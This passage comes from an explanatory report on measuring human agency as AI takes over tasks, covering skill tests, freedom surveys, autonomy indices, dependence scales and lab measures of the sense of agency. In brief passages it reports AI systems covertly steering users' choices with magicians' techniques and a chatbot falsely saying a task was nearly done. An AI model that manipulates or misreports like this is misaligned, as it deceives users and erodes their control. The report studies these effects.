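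### The objection from GPS

Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers behind the Polish study, told MedPage Today (2025) that the doctors' loss resembles a "Google Maps effect", in which people who rely on the app can no longer use an ordinary map. The comparison also suggests an objection to testing people without AI. Many people who can't read a map now travel further and get lost less often than they used to. On this view they have gained agency, and a test with a paper map measures a skill they no longer need.

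Bea's scores support the objection. With the AI system she scores 90, and without it she scores 60 instead of her old 70. If the system worked only a third of the time, her average would be (90 + 60 + 60) / 3 = 70, the same as before she had it. If it works more often than that, she is better off on average. Keeping up the old skill would also take time that she could spend on something she cares about more. Oh and colleagues similarly regard the difficulties in their diary study as signs that work has adapted to a new tool, not as individual failings.

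The objection is right about many skills, including navigation for most drivers, but it depends on people being able to tell when the system is wrong. A driver whose GPS makes a mistake finds out on arriving in the wrong place. Someone with an unsuitable pension may find out twenty years later, and a doctor who relies on AI to spot adenomas gets no warning when it misses one. Sánchez reports that in smaller studies, people read medical images much less accurately when the AI made wrong suggestions or missed a cancer. When errors are hard to see, losing the skill reduces a person's effective power even while the system is running.

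Researchers can test whether people still notice an AI system's mistakes without taking the system away. They can add a few faulty recommendations to a set of practice cases and count how many the person catches. Bea might no longer be able to complete a tax return by herself but still notice that the system had left out the cost of her van. She would then have kept the part of the skill she needs to supervise the system.

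An average score also doesn't show which situations people fail in. If a hiker loses her phone signal in fog and can't navigate, a hundred successful trips to the supermarket don't make up for it. For tasks like this, a researcher should weight the unassisted score by the harm a failure would do, and check whether the person carries a map or has a companion who can read one.

People also need some skills to learn others, a point Liu and colleagues make about fractions and reading. A calculator can handle fractions, but a child who never understands them will struggle with algebra, a much greater loss than an adult forgetting long division. Liu and colleagues also suggest that people who never work alone don't learn what they are capable of, so they may give up on things they could do.

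Losing a skill can be harmless for one person but serious when almost everyone loses it. A driver who can't read a map can still ask passers-by for directions, as long as they know the way without their phones. Shops stop selling maps as fewer people buy them. As these alternatives disappear, the company that supplies directions gains the kind of power over its users that Pettit objects to. A test of fallback capability should therefore cover help from other people as well as the person's own skill, and researchers should repeat it as adoption spreads.

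Finally, some people value doing a task themselves, and participants in the diary study felt that work they did without AI was more their own. For everyone else, losing a skill reduces agency only if they need it to catch errors, learn something else, or cope when they have no good alternative.

### What removal would show for the six people

Rosa's loss is the clearest. She still knows how to book an appointment by telephone or at a desk, so she would get full marks on a test of skill alone. But both routes have closed, and she would have no way to make an appointment if the booking system failed.

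Ines could do the family's shopping without the AI agent next Saturday, and she keeps in practice when her mother visits. The village shop is still open and nobody requires her to use the agent, so measuring her fallback capability correctly shows that she can still choose to shop without it.

Martin might do well on the standard test. He could perhaps still pick a reasonable pension plan if he had an evening and some brochures, and he is free to refuse the company's proposal. The test would then miss his loss, because he has a fallback that he doesn't use. Researchers could learn more by including a faulty proposal in a practice set. If he also approved that one without reading it, they would know that he couldn't be relied on to catch a real mistake.

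Yusuf can read and compare job advertisements as well as ever, but the website no longer has the full list of vacancies. He has a fallback only if another site or a job centre offers such a list. Researchers could ask him to look for work for a day without the website and see whether he finds the apprenticeship.

Helen doesn't use AI herself, so a test can't take it away from her. If the scheduling software broke down, her manager might go back to reading the forms, and she would get more say over her hours. Asking what she is allowed to do would show that she can't opt out of the software, but not that her form has no effect.

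Tomas would have the largest gap, since he can't read his letters without his AI system. His skill hasn't fallen, because he couldn't read them before either. But his neighbour used to read to him every Sunday, and she may have stopped coming now that he doesn't need her. If she would no longer help, he can do less without the system than he could before he had it, even though he can do far more on an ordinary day.

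## Asking people how free, autonomous and capable they feel

Tests that people take without AI are too slow and expensive to run on a whole population every year. Asking people how much control they feel they have takes seconds, and survey organisations have done it since the early 1980s. The answers matter in themselves, because people who believe they can't change anything seldom try to. But how free or helpless people feel may not match whether they are gaining or losing effective power.

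### Questions about life as a whole

The best-known question comes from the World Values Survey, which has worked in more than 120 societies since it began in 1981. Interviewers explain that some people feel free to direct their own lives, while others feel that nothing they do makes a difference. Respondents then rate their own "freedom of choice and control" from 1 (none at all) to 10 (a great deal). IHSN's *How much freedom of choice and control (Q48)* (2024) lists this as question 48 in the survey's seventh wave. The combined data end in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they mostly show how people felt before they had chatbots.

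Worldwide averages from this survey are a poor guide to change over time. The first-wave answers in VoxDash's *How much freedom of choice and control* have a mean of about 6.9, and the third-wave answers in its *Freedom of choice about control over life* have a mean of about 6.6. But the third wave had roughly five times as many respondents, from a different mix of countries, so the fall may only reflect whom the interviewers asked. Researchers looking for a trend have to compare only countries that took part in both waves.

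Since 2006, the American polling company Gallup has asked a simpler question, whether people are satisfied or dissatisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives. Gallup's *People Worldwide More Satisfied With Their Freedom in Life* (2026) reports that 82 per cent of adults in the median country were satisfied in 2025, up from 71 per cent in 2006 and 65 per cent in 2008. The figure has stayed near 80 per cent since 2017.

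In some rich democracies, the share of people who were satisfied fell instead. Between 2006 and 2025, it dropped by 16 percentage points in the United States, 15 in France, 13 in the United Kingdom and 10 in Canada. Gallup's data don't link the fall to AI, though many people in these countries use it. Answers are closely associated with how people feel about their household finances, so higher prices could lower the figure even if nobody had lost any choices to AI. The question also has only two answers, so someone whose satisfaction drops from high to moderate will probably still say "satisfied".

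How free people feel can differ widely from how free they are. Freedom House, which rates countries on political rights and civil liberties, has recorded a steady worldwide decline over the same two decades. More than 90 per cent of people in Cambodia, Vietnam, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates say they are satisfied, although Freedom House gives those countries very low scores. In Greece, which scores well, only 48 per cent say so. Gallup suggests that its question is more about daily life than political rights, and that people in repressive countries may feel pressure to say they are satisfied.

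For a third question, the "ladder of power", people imagine ten steps, with those who have no power or rights on the bottom step and those who have a lot of both on the top one. Alkire quotes the version from the Moving Out of Poverty study, in which respondents say which step they are on today and which they were on ten years ago. The second answer lets researchers estimate a trend from a single interview, which could help when nobody surveyed people before they had AI. But people's memories of how much power they had may depend on how they feel now.

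The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) asked about agency and AI together in a survey for its Human Development Report 2025. The survey covered 21 countries and 36 languages, according to UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025). Interviewers questioned about 1,000 people in each country between November 2024 and January 2025, mostly by telephone. UNDP's presentation of the results, *A matter of choice*, compares people's sense of agency now with their sense of agency in "an AI-defined future". This comparison measures hopes and fears more than experience. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025) notes that only about 20 per cent of respondents were already using AI, though about two-thirds of those outside the most developed countries expected to use it in education, health or work. If UNDP asked the same people again in a few years, it could compare their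 expectations with what they then felt.

### One answer for many parts of life

Alkire's objection to the ladder, that researchers don't know what a respondent has in mind, applies to all these questions. One woman may be thinking of her husband, another of her boss, and a third of the government because an election is coming. If the first woman thinks of her boss in the next survey, her answer may change even though her life hasn't.

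Averaging over many parts of life also hides losses in any one of them. Suppose Nadia would rate her control at 7 in each of ten parts of her life, and answers the overall question with the average. If an AI system takes over her finances and her control there falls to 3, her average drops to 6.6, which still rounds to 7, so her answer doesn't change. Even if people could answer in decimals, the same loss for one adult in ten would lower the national mean by only 0.04. With answers as spread out as those in the World Values Survey's first wave, researchers would need about 50,000 respondents in each year for a good chance of detecting that drop.

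Alkire reports that evidence has called into question the general assumption that agency in one part of life spreads to the others. If it did spread, a woman who takes office in a women's organisation, for instance, might become more confident about making decisions at home, and one measure might still be enough.

### The Relative Autonomy Index

Why someone does something can be more informative than how free they feel. Two people may use an AI system to write reports, one because it helps and the other because a manager insists. The *Relative Autonomy Index* measures this difference. It comes from the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci's self-determination theory, which places motives on a line from pressure to full endorsement.

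Vaz, Alkire and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Autonomy*, use a version with three motives. *External* motivation is the wish to avoid punishment or gain a reward. *Introjected* motivation is the wish to avoid blame or have others speak well of one. *Autonomous* motivation reflects a person's own values or interests. Respondents rate how true each is of their actions in one area of life, from 1 (never true) to 4 (always true), and researchers combine the ratings:

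Index = −2 × external − 1 × introjected + 3 × autonomous

The lowest possible score is −8 − 4 + 3 = −9 and the highest is −2 − 1 + 12 = 9. A positive score means the person acts more from their own values than under pressure.

Suppose Callum works in a care home that tells its staff to write their daily notes with an AI system. He answers the questions soon after the system arrives and again a year later.

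| Motive | Weight | First rating | Contribution | Rating a year later | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External | −2 | 4 | −8 | 4 | −8 |
| Introjected | −1 | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| Autonomous | +3 | 2 | +6 | 4 | +12 |
| **Index** | | | **−4** | | **+2** |

His employer still requires the system, but his score has moved from the controlled side of the scale to the autonomous side. He may have found that the notes help the residents, or he may have talked himself into liking something he can't avoid. A researcher who saw only his total score would miss that the pressure on him had not changed. People can hold several kinds of motive at once, as MAGNET's *Motivational Autonomy and Internalized Norms* (2023), a guide to a similar survey tool, points out.

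The weights add up to zero, so someone who answers "always true" to everything scores 0. This stops people from raising their scores just by being agreeable. But someone with no strong motive of any kind also scores 0, which is another reason to publish the three ratings alongside the index.

Vaz and colleagues tested the index with data from 5,500 households in rural Bangladesh, covering 13 areas of decision such as crops, health and religion. Age, education and income were poor substitutes for the index, so it adds information that a person's circumstances don't provide. In theory, motives next to each other on the line should go together most often. Men's answers about farming fitted this, but among women the closest link was between external and autonomous motivation, which are at opposite ends of the line. Perhaps many women valued doing what others demanded of them, or did not distinguish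 between the questions as the researchers intended.

According to ANSIRH, a research group that catalogues such measures, the three sets of questions each had a Cronbach's alpha between 0.87 and 0.99 in Bangladesh. *Cronbach's alpha* shows how closely answers to related questions agree, with 1 as the maximum. A value as high as 0.99 may mean that people gave the same answer for every area of life, which would defeat the purpose of asking about each one.

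The survey's greatest weakness for measuring delegation is that interviewers asked about an area only if the person made decisions in it. Only 636 people took part in decisions in all 13 areas. If surveys about AI did the same, they would leave out people who had handed their decisions over. The average score could then rise simply because reluctant deciders had delegated to an AI system and only the enthusiasts were left. Surveys should put the questions to everyone and ask people who have delegated a decision why they leave it to the system.

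The question should also mention being forced by circumstances, which the theory counts as external motivation. It currently mentions only punishment and reward, so someone who uses an AI system because the alternatives no longer exist may truthfully answer "never true". Adding "or because you have no other way to do it" would include them.

Researchers sometimes apply a pass mark to the index, which makes it less sensitive to change. *Understanding female and male empowerment in Burkina Faso* counted people as having adequate autonomy over their income if their own values motivated them more than coercion or fear of disapproval did. Under such a rule, someone whose score fell from 8 to 2 would pass both times.

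### Autonomy as a trait, and confidence in one's abilities

The Index of Autonomous Functioning, which Weinstein, Przybylski and Ryan published in 2012, has 15 statements, five on whether a person's actions fit their values, five on whether they take an interest in their own reactions, and five on how easily others can pressure them. Because it measures what someone is usually like, their score is unlikely to change when they hand over their shopping or pension to an AI system. The index may be more useful for predicting who will give in to an AI system's suggestions.

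Scales of *basic psychological needs* are more likely to detect a change in circumstances. According to self-determination theory, people need autonomy, competence and good relations with others. The most widely used scale has separate statements about whether each need is satisfied and whether something frustrates it. This helps distinguish a worker who has lost interest in her job from one who feels forced to follow all of the software's instructions, since both might score low on satisfaction.

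*Self-efficacy* is a person's belief that they can do what a situation requires. The General Self-Efficacy Scale has ten statements about coping with problems, each rated from 1 to 4, so totals range from 10 to 40. The statements are about what "I" can do, and someone who always has a chatbot available may count its help as their own ability. If their total rises from 28 to 33 after they start using a chatbot, they may have learned something, or they may just expect to have help.

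Bandura, who developed the idea of self-efficacy, preferred specific questions about increasingly difficult tasks. A practice question that Alkire quotes asks people how sure they are that they could lift 5 pounds, then 10, 20, 50 and so on up to 1,000. Researchers could ask the same about writing letters, from cancelling a subscription to appealing against a tax bill, and see at which point people stop feeling confident.

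These questions also suit *proxy agency*, which means getting others to act on your behalf. Bandura thought people sometimes do this to avoid responsibility and stress. To study AI, a researcher should ask people how confident they are that they could do the same task alone, with other people's help and with an AI system. Suppose a man rates his confidence that he could win a dispute with his landlord at 30 out of 100 alone, 50 with his friends' help and 85 with an AI system. If his ratings two years later are 15, 30 and 90, he feels more capable than before as long as the system works, but less capable without it. A researcher who asked only one question about confidence would probably see only the rise.

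People may also believe they can get good results from a proxy, such as an AI system, without being able to tell whether those results are good. It would help to ask how sure they are that they would notice the system's mistakes, then show them a set of faulty recommendations to test whether they do.

### Scales of dependence on AI

Some new questionnaires ask directly about dependence on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Oh and colleagues mention two, the LLM Dependence Scale and the LLM-D12. They used part of the LLM-D12 to choose participants for their four-day trial without AI.

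The LLM-D12 uses two groups of statements, twelve in total, to measure *instrumental dependency*, which is reliance on an LLM for thinking and making decisions, and *relationship dependency*, which is treating it as a companion. Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model*, tested a translation on 387 regular users, mostly women, with an average age of 25. The final version kept 11 statements. Answers within each group were consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.83 for instrumental and 0.88 for relationship dependency.

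The Turkish study also found no link between dependency and people's enjoyment of thinking. Coşkun Aslan and colleagues suggest that people may be handing over mental work strategically rather than to avoid thinking. That is plausible, but the result has other possible explanations, and a questionnaire cannot show whether the strategy is a good one.

*Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) found the same two groups of statements among Spanish speakers. The statement about using the system solely as a tool fitted relationship dependency less well than the others, as it had in other languages. People who used LLMs several times a day had higher instrumental dependency than those who used them less than daily, but not higher relationship dependency.

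Frequent use is not the same as dependence, though. In the Korean trial, which scored instrumental dependency from 6 to 36, the four participants who used LLMs more than twenty times a day averaged 21.5, while the two who used them six to ten times a day averaged 25.5. Ten people selected for heavy use can't establish a general pattern, but their scores show why a log of use can't replace the questionnaire.

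The validation studies show that people's answers to the statements are correlated, but not that high scorers have lost any skill. Researchers would have to give people the scale and then test them without AI to see whether high scorers had lost more skill than low scorers.

### Fifty-one people who use AI every day

The most detailed account of how people feel about AI and their own agency comes from long interviews. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a study of 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore, carried out between April and July 2025. Google funded the study, and most of the researchers worked at its subsidiary Jigsaw or at the consultancy Gemic. Participants recorded short videos about three experiences with AI, then gave two-hour interviews at home or at work. A friend or relative joined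 some interviews so that the researchers could compare the two accounts.

Participants most often reported a stronger sense of agency, by which Beacock and colleagues mean a general feeling of being capable, not the momentary feeling of controlling an action. They said AI helped them get tasks done, think clearly, handle their emotions and deal with other people. Fewer said it helped them with large institutions, though one parent in Singapore felt better able to judge the specialists treating their son, who has autism.

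These feelings persisted even after chatbots made serious mistakes. A business owner named Rhonda (all the names are pseudonyms) asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. The chatbot repeatedly told her that it was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt it had taken her from 60 per cent of her potential to over 80 per cent.

Many of the same people feared that AI was weakening them. Travis, who used it to analyse data, caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and worried about "getting dumb". Valerie used the time AI saved her to take longer lunches with colleagues but did not want to become too reliant on it. Few felt that AI gave them more influence over society, and one participant described a "feeling of powerlessness" about its effects. A survey of personal control could therefore show an increase in that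 control while people felt they had less say over the world they lived in.

The gains may be real. Liam photographed a broken door, learned the name of the part he needed and fixed it. Charmaine believed that better emails and preparation had earned her more respect and higher pay. People with unstable lives and little support reported the largest gains, as one would expect if AI gave them help they lacked. Isaac, who had felt in control of his life since childhood, used AI often and reported no gain.

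On the other reading, the feeling no longer matches the facts. People in difficulty may also respond most to encouragement, and a young musician named Sheilagh thought AI's effect on her came from its reassurance. Beacock and colleagues warn that some gains may be illusory, or may consist of confidence without new skills or material benefits. The sample also makes the gains look more common than they are, because it included only daily chatbot users and left out people who had tried one, found it useless or harmful, and stopped.

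The right reading depends on the claim. A repaired door is a real gain, and a payslip could confirm Charmaine's pay rise, although not that AI caused it. Nobody can check what share of her potential Rhonda has reached. Researchers can also test the fears about lost ability, using the methods for testing people without AI. Angela, who had several jobs and was estranged from her family, said that her best friend "used to be my ChatGPT". Asking AI for advice may be better than having nobody to ask, but a researcher should also find out whether she could still turn to her friend.

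### How scores can stay level during a loss

People can lose options without reporting it because they stop wanting what they can't have. The philosopher Jon Elster called the result an *adaptive preference* and illustrated it in *Sour Grapes* (1983) with the fable of the fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguished this from deliberately changing what one wants, as when a woman thinks it over and decides she would rather not spend her Saturdays choosing groceries. Someone who loses interest in choosing music because an app always does it may instead have formed an adaptive preference.

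Sen used the same idea to argue against judging people's lives by their satisfaction. People in lasting poverty may learn to take pleasure in small things and want only what seems possible, so their answers understate how much they lack. Martha Nussbaum, who developed the capability approach with him, describes an Indian woman named Jayamma who carried bricks at a kiln for decades. Men there moved on to better-paid work that was closed to women, and she accepted this as the way things were.

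Losing the habit of choosing a film is trivial by comparison, but it poses the same measurement problem. If people give up decisions and then stop caring about them, a satisfaction question will show no loss unless researchers also recorded what people wanted beforehand.

Scores can also stay level because people's standard of comparison changes. Suppose a man makes 40 of his household's last 50 decisions himself, and so do his neighbours. He rates his control as average, 6 out of 10. Five years later, he and his neighbours each make 20 and leave 30 to AI systems. His control is still average, so he still rates it 6. People who judge their control by comparing themselves with others are less likely to notice a loss when more of those others share it.

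One way to detect a shifted standard is to ask people to rate their past again. If the man gave himself a 6 five years ago but now says he had an 8 then, his standard has probably moved, though he may also be misremembering. Researchers can also have respondents rate invented people on the same scale, which shows what they mean by a 6. Standards can also shift in the other direction. Gallup's American figures might have fallen because people have fewer choices or because they expect more choices, and answers to the question can't show which.

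People may also take credit for the system's work. Participants in the Korean trial often underestimated how long their tasks would take without an LLM, which suggests that they had counted some of its speed as their own. If the researchers had asked them beforehand how productive they were, their answers would have described the person and the LLM together. But the same participants felt that work done with AI was less their own.

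Finally, UNDP's *A Matter of Choice*, the full text of the Human Development Report 2025, points out that a person who is comfortable delegating a choice may have no way of knowing when the machine's choices change. An investment service might change its recommendations without affecting the customer's satisfaction. Immediate approval is no better as a check, since Claude's users gave above-average ratings to the conversations most likely to disempower them.

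### Whether to overrule what people report

One objection is that researchers should not tell contented people that they are unfree. People know their own lives, and outsiders who claim to know better have often been wrong. In some places, for example, a woman may prefer to travel with a relative because it protects her from harassment and keeps her family's support. A survey that counted only the journeys she made alone would record her preference as oppression. Similarly, a person who is glad to let an AI system plan his meals may have better uses for his attention.

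In *Organising Concepts of 'Women's Empowerment' for Measurement*, Gram, Morrison and Skordis-Worrall (2018) treat it as a basic design choice whether such a measure uses each person's own terms or outsiders' standards. Vaz and colleagues consider it a strength of the Relative Autonomy Index that it tries to reflect people's own values instead of imposing a definition.

The reply is persuasive about values but not about facts. If a woman says that she doesn't mind who chooses her investments, a researcher should accept that. If she says that the system takes her wishes into account, and the company's records show that it doesn't, correcting her is not paternalistic. The researcher can explain how the system works and ask again, and if the woman is still content, she has made an informed judgement.

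Adaptive preferences are harder, since even an informed person may be content only because she has forgotten what it was like to choose. The researcher can record both that she is satisfied and that her options have shrunk, without deciding for her which matters more. Publishing the loss of options lets other people, and perhaps her later self, decide whether they want the same arrangement, without forcing her to choose her own investments.

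### What the six people would report

Ines and Martin could both get the highest possible score on the Relative Autonomy Index. Neither acts under pressure. Ines leaves the shopping to her agent because it buys what she values, and Martin approves his pension company's proposals because he wants a comfortable retirement. Each would rate the external and introjected motives 1 and the autonomous motive 4, which gives a score of 9. That score is accurate for Ines, but Martin has lost his effective power, and he would probably still report feeling free and satisfied. His answer might change if a researcher told him that everyone his age gets the same proposal.

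Yusuf also acts for his own reasons when he compares jobs, so the index would not measure his loss. He might become less satisfied with his freedom if he ended up in worse-paid work, but he would be more likely to blame the economy than the website's ranking.

With the standard wording, Rosa could score 9 as well, because nobody punishes or rewards her for using the booking system and she values seeing her doctor. If the first question also mentioned having no other way, she might rate it 4, and her score would fall to −8 − 1 + 12 = 3. The statements about frustrated autonomy in the needs scales might reflect her loss too, if they were about booking rather than her life in general.

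Tomas would correctly report more control and more confidence. He might also score highest of the six on instrumental dependency in the LLM-D12, which a careless reader could mistake for a loss of agency. Asking him to rate his confidence separately with the AI system, with his neighbour and alone would prevent that mistake.

A simple question might detect Helen's loss, although more elaborate measures miss it. She believes her manager still reads her form, but she now gets the shifts she wants less often. If an interviewer asked her every year how much control she had over her working hours, her rating would probably fall, even if she didn't know why.

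## Measuring the sense of agency in the laboratory

To rate her control over her working hours, Helen has to think back over months of shifts. Psychologists can also measure how much control a person experiences over a single act, such as pressing a key, sometimes without mentioning control. The *sense of agency* is the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, outside events. It is much narrower than agency in Sen's sense, and it can be mistaken. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that people can feel they did something they didn't do, or do something without feeling that they did it. After certain brain injuries, for example, a person's hand may reach for nearby objects in a movement the person experiences as involuntary.

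### Feeling, judgement and three levels

Someone who flips a switch and sees the light come on usually has a faint background impression of having caused it. This is the *feeling of agency*, and it comes before any reflection. If somebody then asks who turned on the light, she thinks about what happened and answers "I did". That answer is a *judgement of agency*. Unlike the feeling, it can take account of facts such as the light being on a timer.

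The *comparator model* is a common explanation of the sense of agency. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also predicts the movement's results. If what the person then sees, hears and touches matches the prediction, they feel that they caused it.

Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, distinguishes three things a person can have a sense of agency over. A man who orders a taxi with an app may feel that he made up his own mind to go out (the decision), that he moved his finger (the action), and that he made the taxi come (the outcome). Most research has dealt with outcomes and some with actions, while Kong describes measurement at the level of decisions as "almost absent". AI systems that recommend and advise have most of their influence on decisions.

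### Binding, step by step

The best-known measure of the sense of agency relies on people's tendency to perceive a voluntary act and its result as closer together in time than they were. Patrick Haggard and co-authors reported this effect in 2002 and called it *intentional binding*.

In the clock method, a participant watches a hand sweep round a dial and presses a key whenever she likes. A tone sounds 250 milliseconds (ms) later. When the clock stops, she says where the hand was when she pressed the key or, in separate rounds, when she heard the tone. In control rounds, she presses the key and no tone follows, or she hears a tone without pressing the key. The control rounds show whether she tends to read the clock early or late.

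These are invented results for one person. Each error is the time she reported minus the true time.

| Event | Average error on its own | Average error when the key causes the tone | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key press | −5 ms | +15 ms | 20 ms later |
| Tone | +10 ms | −40 ms | 50 ms earlier |

Her *action binding* is 20 ms and her *outcome binding* is 50 ms. Some researchers add the two, which gives her a score of 70 ms. Her control rounds suggest she would have placed the two events 265 ms apart, but she placed them only 195 ms apart when one caused the other.

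The clock method is slow and doesn't work well if participants have to look at something else. In *interval estimation*, the alternative, participants say how long the gap between the act and the result was. If the true gap was 400 ms and someone says 350, the error is −50 ms. This method is quicker but can't show whether the act or the result seemed to move. Without a control condition, someone who underestimates every short interval would also appear to have a strong sense of agency.

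### What binding measures

The original evidence that binding reflects agency was that it disappeared when something else moved the person's finger. Later experiments cast doubt on this. *Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026), a theoretical paper on choice and the sense of agency, cites studies that found binding when the cause was mechanical, and others that found similar binding for voluntary and passive movements. *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?* (Dewey and Knoblich, 2014) mentions studies that found binding when people watched somebody else act. Binding may therefore show only that a person perceives one event as the cause of another, whether or not they produced the first.

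The best evidence on the other side comes from *Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 75 studies. Both kinds of binding were stronger for more voluntary actions, but outcome binding, the larger of the two, also depended on which sense perceived the result, whether the result was pleasant, and how long it was delayed. Haggard is a co-author, and pooling studies doesn't remove their flaws. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception*, a critical review, argues that much of the research comparing voluntary and involuntary actions had faulty methods, and that where intention did make a difference, it was rather small.

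Binding seems most likely to reflect perceived causation and, to a lesser extent, voluntary action. A difference between two binding scores is therefore evidence about agency only if the sounds, delays and rewards were the same in both conditions.

Binding may sometimes change when people are pressured into a choice. Haggard and other researchers found in 2016 that it was weaker when people acted under coercion, even though they made the movements normally. Results on choice itself are mixed. Toida cites one study in which binding grew with the number of actions people could choose from, and another in which having a choice changed people's ratings of their agency but not their binding.

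### Asking instead of timing

Researchers can also ask people to rate their control after each act. The Sense of Agency Scale, which Tapal, Oren, Dar and Eitam published in 2017, measures a person's general experience of agency. People rate 13 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statements cover both positive agency, such as being the author of one's actions, and negative agency, such as the feeling that one's actions just happen.

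The scale covers control over mind, body and immediate surroundings, whereas the long-term autonomy scales measure whether people act for reasons of their own. A healthy person who lets an AI system run her finances still feels that her hands move when she wants them to, so her score would hardly change. The scale is therefore better suited to clinical research than to research on delegation. Dar also co-wrote a review of the sense of agency in obsessive-compulsive disorder, Borrelli, Tonna and Dar's *An investigation of the experience of control through the sense of agency* (2024).

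Ratings and binding can't stand in for each other. Kong notes that the two often turn out to be uncorrelated.

### Machines that help and machines that obey

David Coyle and co-authors introduced binding to research on computers in 2012. In one experiment, they varied how much a computer helped people complete a task. A little help left the sense of agency intact, but a lot of help reduced it, even when it got people to their goal. Berberian and co-authors reported similar results the same year for automated air traffic control, where the sense of agency could also fall while people were getting what they wanted.

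Those machines helped people with a task, while an AI agent takes an instruction and acts on it alone. Pfister, Obhi and colleagues studied the same arrangement between two people in *Action and perception in social contexts* (2014). One person pressed a key to signal a second person to press another key, which produced an effect. The first person showed binding for the second person's action, but neither showed it for the final effect.

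In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) replaced the second person with a computer in two online experiments. In the first, 36 people pressed a key, which caused a beep. A synthetic voice then named a direction, and a square on the screen moved that way. Participants underestimated the gap between their key press and the beep, which indicates binding, but overestimated the gap between the voice and the square's movement.

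The second experiment, with 50 people, used points to give participants a reason to care about the outcome. A cartoon ghost moved left or right and won or lost ten points. In the *specific* condition, participants pressed an arrow key, the voice repeated the direction, and the ghost moved that way. In the *general* condition, they pressed the space bar, and the computer picked a direction at random. Participants estimated one of the two gaps in each round. Occasionally, they also rated how much they had caused the ghost's last movement, from 0 ("I did not cause the movement") to 4 ("It was me who caused the movement").

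The average error was −42 ms for the gap between the key press and the voice, and +31 ms for the gap between the voice and the ghost's movement. Didion and colleagues conclude that people felt agency over the computer's response to their instruction but not over the final result. These errors did not depend on whether the instruction was specific, but the ratings differed sharply. People mostly judged that they had caused the movement when they had picked the direction, and mostly judged that they had not when the computer picked it, even if they won points.

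Participants' ratings tracked their effective power over the ghost, but intentional binding did not. With the arrow keys, people could make the ghost go whichever way they wanted, so their preference was decisive by Pettit's test. With the space bar, their preference made no difference.

The timing results are less secure than the ratings. Didion and colleagues first removed the effect of each gap's true length, then analysed the remaining errors. With the usual method, these errors average zero over all trials, so a negative average for one gap almost guarantees a positive average for the other. The difference of about 73 ms between the two averages is therefore more informative than whether either is above or below zero. The gaps also differed in kind, since one ran from a key press to a sound and the other from a sound to a movement on the screen.

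Didion and colleagues also say that people judged that they had caused the outcome when it was meaningful. But they asked for this judgement only in the second experiment, so they can't show that people would have judged differently about the meaningless square.

### Choices that magicians direct

In the ghost experiment, people could see whether their choice made a difference. Magicians hide this with *forcing*, a family of techniques for directing a spectator's choice, or its result, while the spectator feels free.

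Pailhès and Kuhn (2020), in *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions*, tested a magician's technique called the Position Force. The experimenter lays four cards face down in a row and asks the participant to push one forward. The third card from the participant's left is the easiest to reach with the right hand. In two experiments with 100 people each, 55 and 48 took that card, compared with the 25 expected by chance. If everyone influenced by the position took the third card and the others spread evenly over all four, the position determined the choice of about 35 people in every 100.

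People who took the third card felt as free as those who took a different one. In the first experiment, they guessed that 40 per cent of people would pick the same card, but 55 per cent did. A small change of wording in the second experiment weakened the force. Of those asked to "push a card", 60 per cent took the third one, compared with 36 per cent of those asked to choose a card and then push it. Those asked to choose first also felt freer, so ratings of freedom can correctly rise when something prompts people to deliberate.

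The effect also occurs with a full deck. In Pailhès and Kuhn's *Influencing choices with conversational primes*, a performer worked hints of the three of diamonds into speech and gestures before people chose any card they liked. Medical Xpress (2020) reports that 17.8 per cent chose that card. About 2 per cent would have done so by chance.

Other forces let the spectator choose freely but stop the choice from affecting the result. In the Criss-Cross force, the magician's card starts on top of the deck. The spectator cuts the deck wherever he likes, and the magician lays the bottom half crosswise on the top half. After distracting him briefly, she lifts off the upper pile and offers him the top card of the lower pile as the one he cut to. This is the card that started on top of the deck, so he would have got it wherever he cut.

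In *The apparent action causation*, Pailhès and Kuhn (2020) had 30 people cut a deck of cards, then gave them a card that the cut had not determined. Another 30, assigned at random, received the card they had cut to. Only two of the first 30 realised that their cut had made no difference. On a scale from 0 to 100, the 60 participants rated their control over the card at about 47 on average, with no clear difference between the groups. The sample was too small to exclude a moderate difference, but if the rating were useful for detecting lost control, the difference should have been large.

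These people had no reason to prefer one face-down card over another, so they lost nothing and had no reason to be on their guard. Someone choosing a pension or a job has reasons to prefer one option, and is probably harder to steer. However, Toida describes an experiment by Wen and co-authors, published in 2026, in which an AI system used magicians' techniques to steer conversations towards a preset target. Participants were designing a virtual environment, and they still reported fairly high agency.

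Toida argues that binding can't register this kind of influence because binding concerns the link between an action and its outcome, not whether a choice feels like one's own. Toida calls the latter *authorship binding*, which has no laboratory measure so far. A spectator who reaches for the third card does compare the cards, pick one and move her own hand, and these real pieces of control help make the whole choice feel like hers. The same is true of someone who picks from a ranked list or taps "approve".

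Kong proposes comparing how people rate decisions they made alone with decisions they adopted after an AI system strongly suggested them, and predicts lower ratings for the second kind. That may be so when people know about the suggestion, but the forcing experiments give little reason to expect it when they don't. Using Toida's distinctions, researchers could ask three questions instead of one: whether the person made the decision, whether they could have chosen something else, and whether anything guided them. Researchers would still have to find out independently what guided the person.

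### Comparing interfaces

Laboratory measures are more useful for comparing ways of operating the same system. In earlier research that Didion and colleagues review, people seemed to feel more agency when they tapped their own skin than when they pressed a button, and less when they gave voice commands. A bank could test whether customers feel more responsible for a payment when they type the amount than when they tell an AI agent to "pay the usual". Customers who feel little responsibility for a payment may be less likely to check it. Didion and colleagues suggest slowing people down at such points so that they think about what they are about to cause.

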